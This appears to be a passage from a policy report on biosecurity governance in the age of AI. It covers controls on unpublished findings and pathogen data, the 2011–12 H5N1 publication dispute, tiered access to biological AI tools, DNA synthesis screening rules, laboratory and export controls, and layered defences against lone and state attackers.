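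Programmes for trusted users could spare many researchers refusals by checking who they are instead of what they ask. They would work best for people at well-known institutions in countries where the company operates. One expert told Gounder that Anthropic's five cases were consistent with legitimate scientists seeking the same help as their American and European colleagues. A programme that relies on institutional reputation would probably turn many such scientists away.

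## Restricting new findings and data before they are published

Everything an AI company might stop its model from repeating was once unpublished, and someone could have withheld it then. Some biosecurity researchers accept that nobody can withdraw knowledge once it is public, and conclude that people should decide whether to restrict a finding before releasing it.

### Why timing matters

Withholding a result that one laboratory obtained last week can be quite effective, at least for a while, because almost nobody may have another way to get it. Restricting a textbook fact achieves little, since nearly every would-be misuser can find it elsewhere.

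A laboratory that withholds a result can still publish it later, whereas publication is irreversible, much as Judge Warren reasoned in the *Progressive* case. This favours caution when people are unsure, but waiting can also do permanent harm, since people can die during a year's delay to a vaccine.

A withheld result stays secret only until someone else discovers and publishes it. If there is a 20 percent chance of that each year, the chance that the result is still secret after five years is about one in three (0.8⁵ is 0.33). An idea that anyone could work out on paper may stay secret for only months. A result that took years of laboratory work should stay secret longer, because a rival needs much the same space, staff and repeated attempts to reproduce it. In such cases physical barriers make information controls more useful, which is nearly the reverse of the usual bottleneck argument.

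A discovery tends to be easiest to restrict when people know least about its dangers. By the time they have the evidence, they have less control over it. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) call this Collingridge's dilemma in *The time window before biological AI spreads*.

### The 2004 National Academies report

After the anthrax letters of 2001, some people proposed that the US government vet biological research and restrict what scientists published. The National Academies' committee report on preventing the misuse of biology, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), compared the field with nuclear weapons research and cryptography, where the government had already tried to control information.

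The committee noted that building a nuclear weapon takes material that is very hard to get, while cryptography takes little more than pencil and paper. Biology falls in between. Nuclear secrecy also had broad support from scientists and the public, and relatively few people had an interest in more openness. In biology, however, civilian uses dominate, and medicine and weapons rely on much the same science.

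Cryptography was a milder model. In the late 1980s the government tried to apply export-control law to some academic papers and to make researchers submit their work to the National Security Agency. It eventually dropped the attempt in exchange for an informal system in which cryptographers often send the agency their papers before publication. The committee suspected that this worked partly because the field was small. The leading cryptography journal published about 20 papers a year, while the American Society for Microbiology's 11 journals published 6,000.

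The committee concluded that mandatory information controls in the life sciences would be difficult and expensive, "with little likely gain in genuine security". Major universities do not allow classified research on campus, so if research were classified, the government would lose the help of many graduate students and young researchers. A vague category of "sensitive" information could also discourage scientists from doing the infectious disease research that biodefence needs.

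The National Academies committee recommended that local biosafety committees, which already reviewed genetic engineering, assess the risks of certain kinds of experiment before the work began. It pointed out that by the time a scientist submits a paper, colleagues may have heard the results at a conference. At the publication stage, it preferred to leave decisions about publication to scientists and journals.

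Some journals had already started screening papers for security risks. In 2002 the American Society for Microbiology received 13,929 manuscripts, gave 313 of them a special security screening and sent two to its full publication board. The low numbers may mean that worrying papers are rare, but the screening mostly covered work on pathogens already on the government's list, so it could have missed dangerous findings about other pathogens.

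The committee thought that its own review system would not stop a determined individual, and that American rules would give little protection unless other countries adopted them.

### The influenza papers

The committee also recommended a national advisory board, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In autumn 2011 the board reviewed two papers on whether H5N1, a dangerous bird flu, could become transmissible through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin the other to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

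In December the board asked the researchers and journals to publish the general findings but leave out details that might help someone misuse them. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), the board was worried about bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals agreed in principle, on the condition that the US government create a way to share the missing details with people who needed them.

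In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended publishing both papers in full. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts, new unpublished evidence about the virus and a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further changes.

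NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasoning. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The majority also worried that if the United States withheld useful findings, other countries would be less willing to cooperate. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and that surveillance systems were too weak to benefit from it soon.

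NIH accepted the board's advice in April. The Dutch government was then still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending the revised paper to *Science*, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). The government later gave permission, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

The board did not reject restriction in principle, though people sometimes treat this outcome as a defeat for the idea. Its members disagreed about how dangerous one paper was and how soon anyone would benefit from it. They all agreed that they critically needed a way to share sensitive findings only with people who had a legitimate use for them. Without one, the board had to choose between showing the details to everyone and hiding them from nearly everyone, including many of the people tracking the virus.

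The board also had to decide only after the experiments were over and the papers had been written. It repeated the advice that scientists should identify such problems early in the research.

### The 2026 proposal on pathogen data

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controlling access to a narrow class of new data about infectious diseases. Some of them also set out the idea in *Science* in February 2026. The proposed system has five levels, based on how much the data might help an AI model learn to do something dangerous. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data that could teach a model what makes a virus with pandemic potential worse than its known natural forms.

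The rules would apply only to data that scientists create in future. Legitimate researchers could still use the data, but the checks would become stricter as the risk rises. At the first restricted level, data providers would manage access and keep a record of it. At higher levels, they would also verify users' identities and then approve particular uses. For the most sensitive data, researchers would work inside a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system where they can run their own code but cannot take the data away. OpenSAFELY already gives researchers access to health records in England this way.

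An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. Bloomfield and colleagues included these protections because NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and their decisions are hard to challenge.

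Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. The paper itself reports only that more than 100 researchers at a 2025 conference endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI. That is meaningful support for data controls in general, but not necessarily for the framework's five levels.

AI changes the case because a model can learn from data that no person could interpret unaided. A would-be misuser might get little from a table of thousands of measurements, but could get answers from a model trained on it. When the developers of the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 left certain viral data out of the training, the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Anyone can now rent computing power and copy code, but producing new biological data still takes money, expertise and laboratory work. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore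 think data may be one of the best places to intervene.

The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. Some of the same researchers found that Evo 2 got better at predicting features of human viruses when they trained it further on viral data that its developers had left out. This supports the claim that data matters, but it also means that training on existing public data, which the proposal would not restrict, can partly reverse the effect of leaving that data out. Restricting new data helps only if models could learn something from it that they can't learn from the old data.

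Bloomfield and colleagues assume that withholding pathogen data from AI models will limit their dangerous capabilities, because it is hard to predict how a virus behaves from its genetic sequence alone. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a 2025 paper, similarly describes a shortage of data on biological function as a barrier to better models. But some models already predict certain features of viruses from sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise their framework if such predictions became good enough. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review, reports that some experts doubt that leaving out pathogen data would limit dangerous capabilities much.

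The 2004 committee's objections apply less strongly to this proposal than to the broad controls it was considering, because checking a few kinds of dataset is much easier than screening thousands of journals. The committee's warning about other countries still applies in full, and Bloomfield and colleagues agree that the system will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

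### Managed access to design tools

Developers can also restrict the AI tools trained on such data. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), propose four levels of risk. At each level, the checks depend on whether people download the tool or use it on the developer's computers.

| Risk of the tool | Who could download it | Who could use a hosted version |
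|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | The same, if they have a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
| High | The same, if they have a specific project that needs it | The same, if they have a reason to use it |

The checks for downloads are stricter because the developer loses control of a tool once someone downloads it, as with open-weight models. A developer that hosts a tool can watch for unusual patterns of use and refuse suspicious requests.

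Carter and Butchello argue that hosting can also widen access, because people need less technical skill and no powerful computer of their own. This helps small laboratories in poor countries, but it could also help an unskilled misuser, so hosting improves security only if somebody monitors how people use the tool. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many monitoring methods are still underdeveloped.

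Some developers already give different users different levels of access. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the full model. Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation called IBBIS arranged tiered access to some of the data and tools from a study of weaknesses in DNA synthesis screening. *Science* published the study itself while access to those materials was restricted, an option the influenza researchers did not have.

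*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an essay by an academic at the University of Virginia, is sympathetic but doubts that university laboratories will take part. Promotion committees took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement, and most would not give the same credit for a tool with restricted access. Somebody would also have to pay to keep a hosted tool running. Carter and Butchello want funders to cover computing costs for developers who follow the rules, which would solve the funding problem but not the lack of credit towards promotion.

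Restrictions can also be temporary. Trump and colleagues propose an "embargo window", a period when a developer holds back a risky biological model so that other people can prepare for it. Their example is from cybersecurity, where Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 serious software flaws before any general release. In biology, people might use the time to improve diagnostic tests or the screening of DNA orders.

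Biological defences change slowly, so a short embargo might not be enough. A June 2026 White House order set up voluntary government access to some AI models for up to 30 days before release, mainly for cybersecurity. Trump and colleagues consider 30 days a poor guide for biology and would end an embargo when specific work is complete. They also warn that companies could use embargoes to protect themselves from competition, so they want independent audits and a public account of what changed.

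### Who decides what is dangerous

All these proposals require somebody to judge how dangerous a finding, dataset or tool is, often without any safe way to test that judgement. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience helped to prepare a report on weaknesses in DNA screening. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), he said that reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because its authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied.

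Bloomfield and colleagues prefer clear technical rules to case-by-case opinions. They criticise earlier American policies because these relied on what scientists "reasonably anticipated" an experiment would produce. Their own definitions of the restricted levels use the same phrase, but they describe these definitions as a first attempt that the Pathogen Data Board would replace with more objective ones. The 2004 committee thought that only expert judgement of each case would be adequate, which is partly why it preferred self-governance to regulation.

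Asking reviewers a narrower question may produce more agreement. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, the company behind ESM3, told the workshop that the company's outside reviewers agreed fairly easily. The company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks instead of hypothetical ones. But this focus could leave out some of the most important risks, because the largest dangers of a new technology may well be hypothetical when the decision has to be made.

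### The single dissenter

One person can publish something even if nearly everyone else agrees to keep it private, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten laboratories independently make the same discovery, and each sincerely tries to work out whether publishing it would do more good than harm. Even if most of them correctly judge that publishing would be harmful, the one that most underestimates the danger will publish, and the others' restraint will achieve nothing.

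If each of *n* groups has an independent chance *p* of deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each group independently has a 5 percent chance of publishing a finding, the chance that at least one publishes it is 5 percent with one group, about 40 percent with ten and about 92 percent with 50.

*Bioinfohazards*, by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, gives an example involving a virus instead of a publication. In 1997 the New Zealand government refused to approve a rabbit virus for pest control. It soon began to spread anyway, and the authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in and released it.

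One response, proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues, is to let a group decide and make its rules binding on everyone. This works only within the group's jurisdiction. In the influenza dispute, the American and Dutch governments applied different rules to the same paper. Journals have even less control over AI tools, since many developers post their work online. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the 2025 workshop that such developers had "completely sidestepped this entire process".

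Another reply is to keep *n* small. Fewer groups can produce a large set of new laboratory data than can write software, so the problem should be less severe for data than for tools. The problem is probably worst for ideas, since anyone might have them.

Groups can also withhold too much. If each of ten reviewers has a 5 percent chance of objecting to a harmless passage, and any one of them can have it removed, the same formula gives a 40 percent chance of removal. Under a majority vote like the NSABB's, the least or most cautious member can't decide the outcome alone, although the majority can still be wrong.

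### Drawing attention and shutting out defenders

When regulators label data as dangerous, people learn that it is worth having. This matters less for the new data in the 2026 proposal, because outsiders could not simply download it. But older data of the same kind would still be public, and the label would draw attention to that too. Regulators could reduce this attention hazard by defining the categories broadly, but broad categories would restrict more harmless research. Bloomfield and colleagues want narrow, precise definitions, which are fairer to scientists but reveal more about which data is dangerous.

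Secrecy can also hide risks from people who might prevent them. Crawford and colleagues describe how, in the early 1970s, a graduate student told other students about an experiment her laboratory was considering. Another scientist heard about it and warned that it might be dangerous, a possibility the laboratory had not fully considered. They also complain that people cut off useful discussions by calling something an information hazard, even when it is already public, and then refuse to explain why.

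Restrictions may do the most harm to people working on defences. Sofroniew acknowledged that leaving viral data out of ESM3 made it less useful to scientists who study viruses or develop vaccines. Controlled access is meant to reduce this harm by letting vaccine researchers apply for data that an anonymous stranger could not get. It might also make some data easier to use. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access partly because American biological data is scattered across systems that do not work well together.

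Data access controls would face their hardest test in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), another essay from the University of Virginia, notes that scientists openly shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020. Vaccine developers were using genetic and structural data before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. Some of the early research on how the virus infects people might have fallen into the most restricted levels of the 2026 proposal.

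Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. The essay objects that in January 2020 nobody knew how serious the COVID-19 outbreak would become, so an expert panel might still have been deliberating when the data was most valuable. An exemption that began automatically when people fell ill would avoid this delay, but it would also allow the release of data about a dangerous new virus before anyone had checked whether it was safe to share.

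## Controls on DNA orders, laboratories and equipment

According to the bottleneck argument, controls should apply to physical things, because anyone who wants to turn a finding into a weapon eventually needs them. In biology, this mainly means controlling DNA orders and exports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) calls these controls the primary regulatory safeguards against making harmful biological agents from scratch, but adds that governments lack the awareness and enforcement capacity to keep up as technical barriers fall.

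### How DNA screening works

DNA synthesis means using chemicals or enzymes to build a DNA sequence from scratch, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* explains. A scientist usually designs the sequence on a computer and orders it from a company, which makes and ships the molecule.

DNA synthesis screening takes place before an order ships. The company compares the order with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also verifies the customer's identity and checks that they have a legitimate use for the product. If either check raises doubts, an employee reviews the case and can question the customer, refuse the order or report it.

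Screening DNA orders is useful because it happens before a design is made into a molecule. People can copy a design on a computer as freely as any other file, but the file cannot infect anyone. To order the molecule, a customer has to give the company the design, a name and an address. The seller therefore learns much more about the buyer's plans from a DNA order than from an order for most other laboratory supplies.

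Researchers have shown that screening has gaps, and some are working on improvements. Google DeepMind has developed a hidden mark for proteins designed with AI, which could give DNA companies more confidence about what they are making, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. The mark is only a proof of concept, and many developers of design tools would have to adopt it before it made much difference.

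Companies began screening DNA orders even though no law required it. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the mid-2000s private organisations developed screening software that companies could choose to use. Epstein and colleagues describe American policy since then as a series of reactions to events.

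### The American rules

In April 2024 the White House made it a condition of federal life-science funding that researchers buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed its screening framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days, but none had appeared by the 3 August deadline. According to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, nobody could tell which standards applied.

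The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. To be approved, a supplier must send orders through a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules take effect in phases and apply fully from October 2027.

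The main improvement on the 2024 framework is independent checking of suppliers, which used to vouch largely for themselves. NIST will now write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test whether screening services and suppliers catch what they should. The Department of Health and Human Services will keep the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). Violators can immediately lose their funding and become ineligible for it for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

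According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a report for *China Science Daily*, Drew Endy of Stanford University thinks the change from voluntary to verified screening is real progress. But he also pointed out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it.

The bigger weakness is that the policy binds only people who take federal research money. Most would-be terrorists presumably do not, though the researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters worked at a government institute. The policy affects people without federal funding only if suppliers decide to screen all their customers. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes they will, which would make it harder for skilled people acting alone to get dangerous DNA. NTI notes that nothing requires them to, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for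 screening. A future president could also revise the policy.

Congress could extend screening to all companies that sell synthetic DNA to American customers. The Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would direct the commerce secretary to write binding rules. It would cover all of these companies and check compliance through audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The House has its own bipartisan bill. Any bill that this Congress fails to pass will lapse in January 2027, and NTI wants a combined version enacted early in the next Congress.

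Mandatory screening and recordkeeping for DNA orders have wide support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter from June 2026 whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that other companies would have to run, so their signatures are not very strong evidence that it is the right one. American DNA manufacturers also signed, and their support is stronger evidence because they would have to do the screening.

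### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. This undermines one of the main advantages of screening, because the company that sold the machine may never see what the owner makes.

The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop machines. The new policy goes further and requires the machine to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, although NIST can approve conditions for limited offline use. This roughly restores the check a DNA company would have made.

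王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rule applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but does not require them to. This problem should shrink as laboratories replace their equipment, though that could take many years.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain relies on guidance. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is meant for everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the country, and it supplements existing laws against misuse. In August 2026 ministers were considering further measures, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). One option was to amend existing law to require laboratories to establish that their customers were legitimate. The story relied on unnamed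 people familiar with the discussions, so it is evidence of what ministers were considering, not of what they had decided.

The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would set common rules on screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, and an advisory group would watch for new risks, including those from AI models, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. One reason the European Commission gives in the proposal is that national screening rules differ or do not exist. The act was still a proposal in August 2026.

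| | Already in place | Proposed or under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded buyers must use approved suppliers, with full effect from October 2027 | Bills to cover all suppliers that sell to American customers |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance | A legal duty to screen |
| European Union | National rules, where they exist | Common binding rules under the Biotech Act |

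Neither the United States nor Britain yet has a law that requires every DNA company to screen orders, and there is no EU-wide law either. Governments have only partly built the controls on materials that some people recommend instead of controls on text.

### Laboratories and dangerous pathogens

Governments license or register laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, because checks on DNA orders do not protect stocks already in freezers. In the United States, laboratories that work with select agents must register with the government, and staff need clearance before handling these agents. British law requires laboratories to notify the government if they hold listed pathogens. These rules mainly keep outsiders away from the material and are less useful against an insider who has passed the checks.

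Governments can also control which experiments are run. In July 2026 the US government issued a policy on high-risk life-science research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, on its principles, which are that some research is too risky to pursue, that the risks of all biomedical research must be assessed and monitored, and that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for how they evaluate and report those risks. Stopping an experiment before it starts avoids the position the US biosecurity board was in with the influenza papers, when the experiments were already over. It also partly serves as an information control, because it leaves the laboratory with no results to publish.

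Better laboratory rules would be useful even if nobody ever attempted an attack. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will increase the amount of biological work and the number of people doing it, which will create more opportunities for accidents. It warns of a "gray zone" of hobbyists, new entrants and poorly funded laboratories that handle dangerous material at the edge of the normal safety system or outside it. Most of them mean no harm, so screening only for malicious customers could miss them. Restricting a textbook, by contrast, could make accidents more likely if it kept safety information from people who needed it.

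Contract laboratories, which run experiments for paying clients, need a different kind of check from DNA companies because they see a whole procedure and usually its result, rather than just a sequence. This gives them a better chance of noticing that something is wrong, although automated laboratories could lose this advantage if no person reads the requests. The case for checking customers is therefore at least as strong for contract laboratories as for DNA companies.

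The law seems less developed for laboratories that run experiments for private clients. The new American policy imposes duties on sellers of DNA and synthesis machines and on federally funded buyers, and these laboratories may not belong to either group. The British option would require laboratories to check their customers, but it seems aimed at those that make DNA.

### Export controls

Export controls require companies to get a licence before they send certain organisms, equipment or technology abroad. More than 40 governments coordinate their lists of controlled items through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement without a treaty.

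Export controls can hinder a covert programme even though a government that cannot buy equipment from one country can often buy something similar from another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that equipment from scattered suppliers may not work together. The programme's staff have to make the stages of the process fit together by themselves, because they cannot easily ask a manufacturer to send an engineer.

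A delay sets a programme back only if the rest of the work has to wait for it, and the whole programme has to wait until its stages work together. If programmes usually get stuck trying to make their stages work together, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests, export controls cause delay where it sets a programme back most.

This reasoning applies much better to large programmes than to small ones. Someone who uses ordinary equipment bought domestically never needs an export licence, and mismatched equipment is less likely to cause problems in a project with few stages.

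### Lone actors and states

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises what appears to be RAND's analysis. It argues that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker but mostly can't block a state programme, so other governments have to deter it.

A lone attacker depends on outside suppliers, who can refuse an order, whereas a state can make its own DNA and license its own laboratories. DNA screening in other countries is at most an inconvenience to a state. Export controls can delay it, perhaps by years, but a state that keeps trying has time to work around them.

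CNAS (2024), an American think tank, judged that states were unlikely to launch large-scale biological attacks soon, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly tried to, but with limited success because the work is so complex. On this account, these groups are more inclined than states to use biological weapons but less able to make them, so physical controls work best against those most likely to attempt an attack. This makes the case for the controls stronger than their record against governments suggests.

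Some groups fall between isolated amateurs and states. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but no state behind it, and a state could secretly supply a group that lacked both money and scientists. Controls designed for isolated amateurs would be too weak against such groups.

Deterrence influences a government's decision to attack, not its ability to do so. One way to deter an attack is to make retaliation likely, which requires knowing who was responsible. According to CGSR (2026), participants at a workshop run by a security research centre at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory expected any attacker to act covertly, so early detection and attribution were central to their discussion. They thought the necessary technology was largely available but nobody had yet combined it into a working system.

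Being able to contain an outbreak quickly also makes a country a less attractive target. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats DNA screening and laboratory regulation as one part of prevention, and has separate chapters on detection, attribution, response and resilience. This deterrent probably works better on a government with military aims than on someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and does not care about the consequences.

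### RAND's layers

RAND's strategy of August 2026 is meant to address the whole range of attackers, from people acting alone to state-backed groups. Its nine measures are intended to manage access to information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse and deter attacks. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Axios that the threat calls for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches". The strategy therefore covers both information and materials and doesn't treat either as a substitute for the other.

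Guerra is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities, because drug companies already restrict access to much of their data and software. Guerra proposes tiered access for the data most open to misuse, which would not require withdrawing textbooks. The pathogen-data framework of Bloomfield and colleagues takes a similar approach.

*Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), an opinion article prompted by scientists' use of AI to produce new viruses, argues that governments should build layers of defence before somebody demonstrates the danger. Guerra thinks AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. Acting early is reasonable because biological defences take years to build, but it means spending money on a threat whose size nobody can yet measure.

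Another paper by RAND researchers comes closer to ranking the options. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) selects seven priorities, which divide roughly as follows:

| Where the measure applies | Priorities |
|---|---|
| AI systems and information | Removing information from models; filtering what goes into and comes out of biological design tools; AI agents for biosecurity; rewards for people who find safety flaws |
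| Materials and equipment | Enforcing existing protections; checking digital records before anyone makes DNA |
| Detection and response | Better surveillance for outbreaks and attribution of attacks |

The paper has four measures on AI and information and two on materials. These numbers are a poor guide to which matters more, because the paper's aim was to make AI safe to use in biology, and one well-enforced rule on materials could do more than several software measures. The first priority for materials, enforcing existing protections, is more informative. It matches the Federation of American Scientists' complaint about weak enforcement and suggests that governments could improve physical controls quite a lot without passing new rules.

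The check on digital records falls between controls on information and controls on materials. It uses information about how someone produced a design to decide whether a company should make it. An AI developer that kept no records could not contribute to this check, so how well the physical control works would depend partly on AI developers.

### Cost and lawful demand

Companies that screen DNA orders pay for software and staff, and can lose business to competitors that don't. Franz, Hovde and Weathers argue in *Competitive Compliance* (2026) that requiring all companies to screen would remove this disadvantage, and that free screening tools have made compliance much cheaper. They cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent, and expect broadly similar results in the United States.

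Screening would still break even if the analysis they cite overestimated the benefits by a factor of three and a half. That margin is less comfortable than it would be for most policies, because the benefit depends on how often screening would prevent a very rare and very costly event, and informed people could easily disagree about that by a factor of ten. According to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), British officials invited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience to present the findings of its cost-benefit study of screening for Britain, published in December 2025. RAND has also used a cost-benefit model to compare screening policies for the EU, without advocating any single one.

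Esvelt expects the new American policy to create a great deal of work for biosafety officers at research institutions. Established firms might also shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out (regulatory capture), which Hopkins (2026) lists among the main risks in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Franz and colleagues think uniform standards would help prevent this. They may be right, but it depends on who writes the standards and whether small companies can afford to meet them.

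Nearly everyone who orders DNA has a lawful reason, so most orders that screening flags will be harmless. Chatbots have the same problem, but DNA companies can handle it better because they can ask the customer a question and then ship the order. A scientist who waits a day for DNA is harmed less than one whose request a chatbot refuses outright. Screening would become a serious burden if reviews took weeks, or if researchers at little-known institutions routinely failed the customer check.

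### Uneven adoption

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants to achieve by 2030. More than 80 percent of DNA providers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent would correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Lawful customers would still get DNA cheaply and easily. Since 80 percent is a target, coverage is presumably well below that now.

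The share of DNA providers that screen orders is only a rough guide to safety. If four out of five screen, an attacker who picks one at random will face a check 80 percent of the time, but a more careful attacker will look for a provider that doesn't screen. This is the strongest reason to require every provider to screen. It is also why Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave careful attackers uncertain about which companies might let an order through. Even a policy aimed purely at materials therefore depends on withholding some information.

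No single country can make such a rule universal. Gronvall objects to the American policy partly because it applies only in the United States. Hopkins is more hopeful, because a foreign company that wants American customers may have to meet American standards, and may then find it simplest to apply them everywhere. This could spread screening faster than a treaty would, but it would work best on large exporters, since companies that sell nothing to Americans would have no incentive to comply.

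### Using both kinds of control

Suppose 100 people attempt an attack. Physical controls would stop 50 of them, and information controls would stop 20. How much the information controls add depends on how much these groups overlap. If all 20 are among the 50, the total stopped is still 50, and the information controls add nothing. If the two controls work independently, the total is 60. If they stop entirely different people, it is 70.

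The bottleneck argument is strongest where hiding information would mostly stop people whom the physical work would have stopped anyway. That may be roughly true of basic textbook knowledge, because someone who cannot find a standard procedure in a library is unlikely to get far with a supplier or in a laboratory.

The overlap could be much smaller for other kinds of help. Trained scientists at respected institutions pass customer checks easily, because the checks are meant to let such people through. One who wanted to do harm might lack knowledge of a neighbouring field or a way past a particular technical problem, and an AI system could supply it. Restricting that help would add protection that customer checks don't, but it would be harder to do fairly, since almost everyone who asks for it is an honest researcher with the same qualifications.

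Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences against pandemics. These defences do not depend on predicting which people a control will stop. They would also help in a natural outbreak, where screening customers and restricting publications would not.
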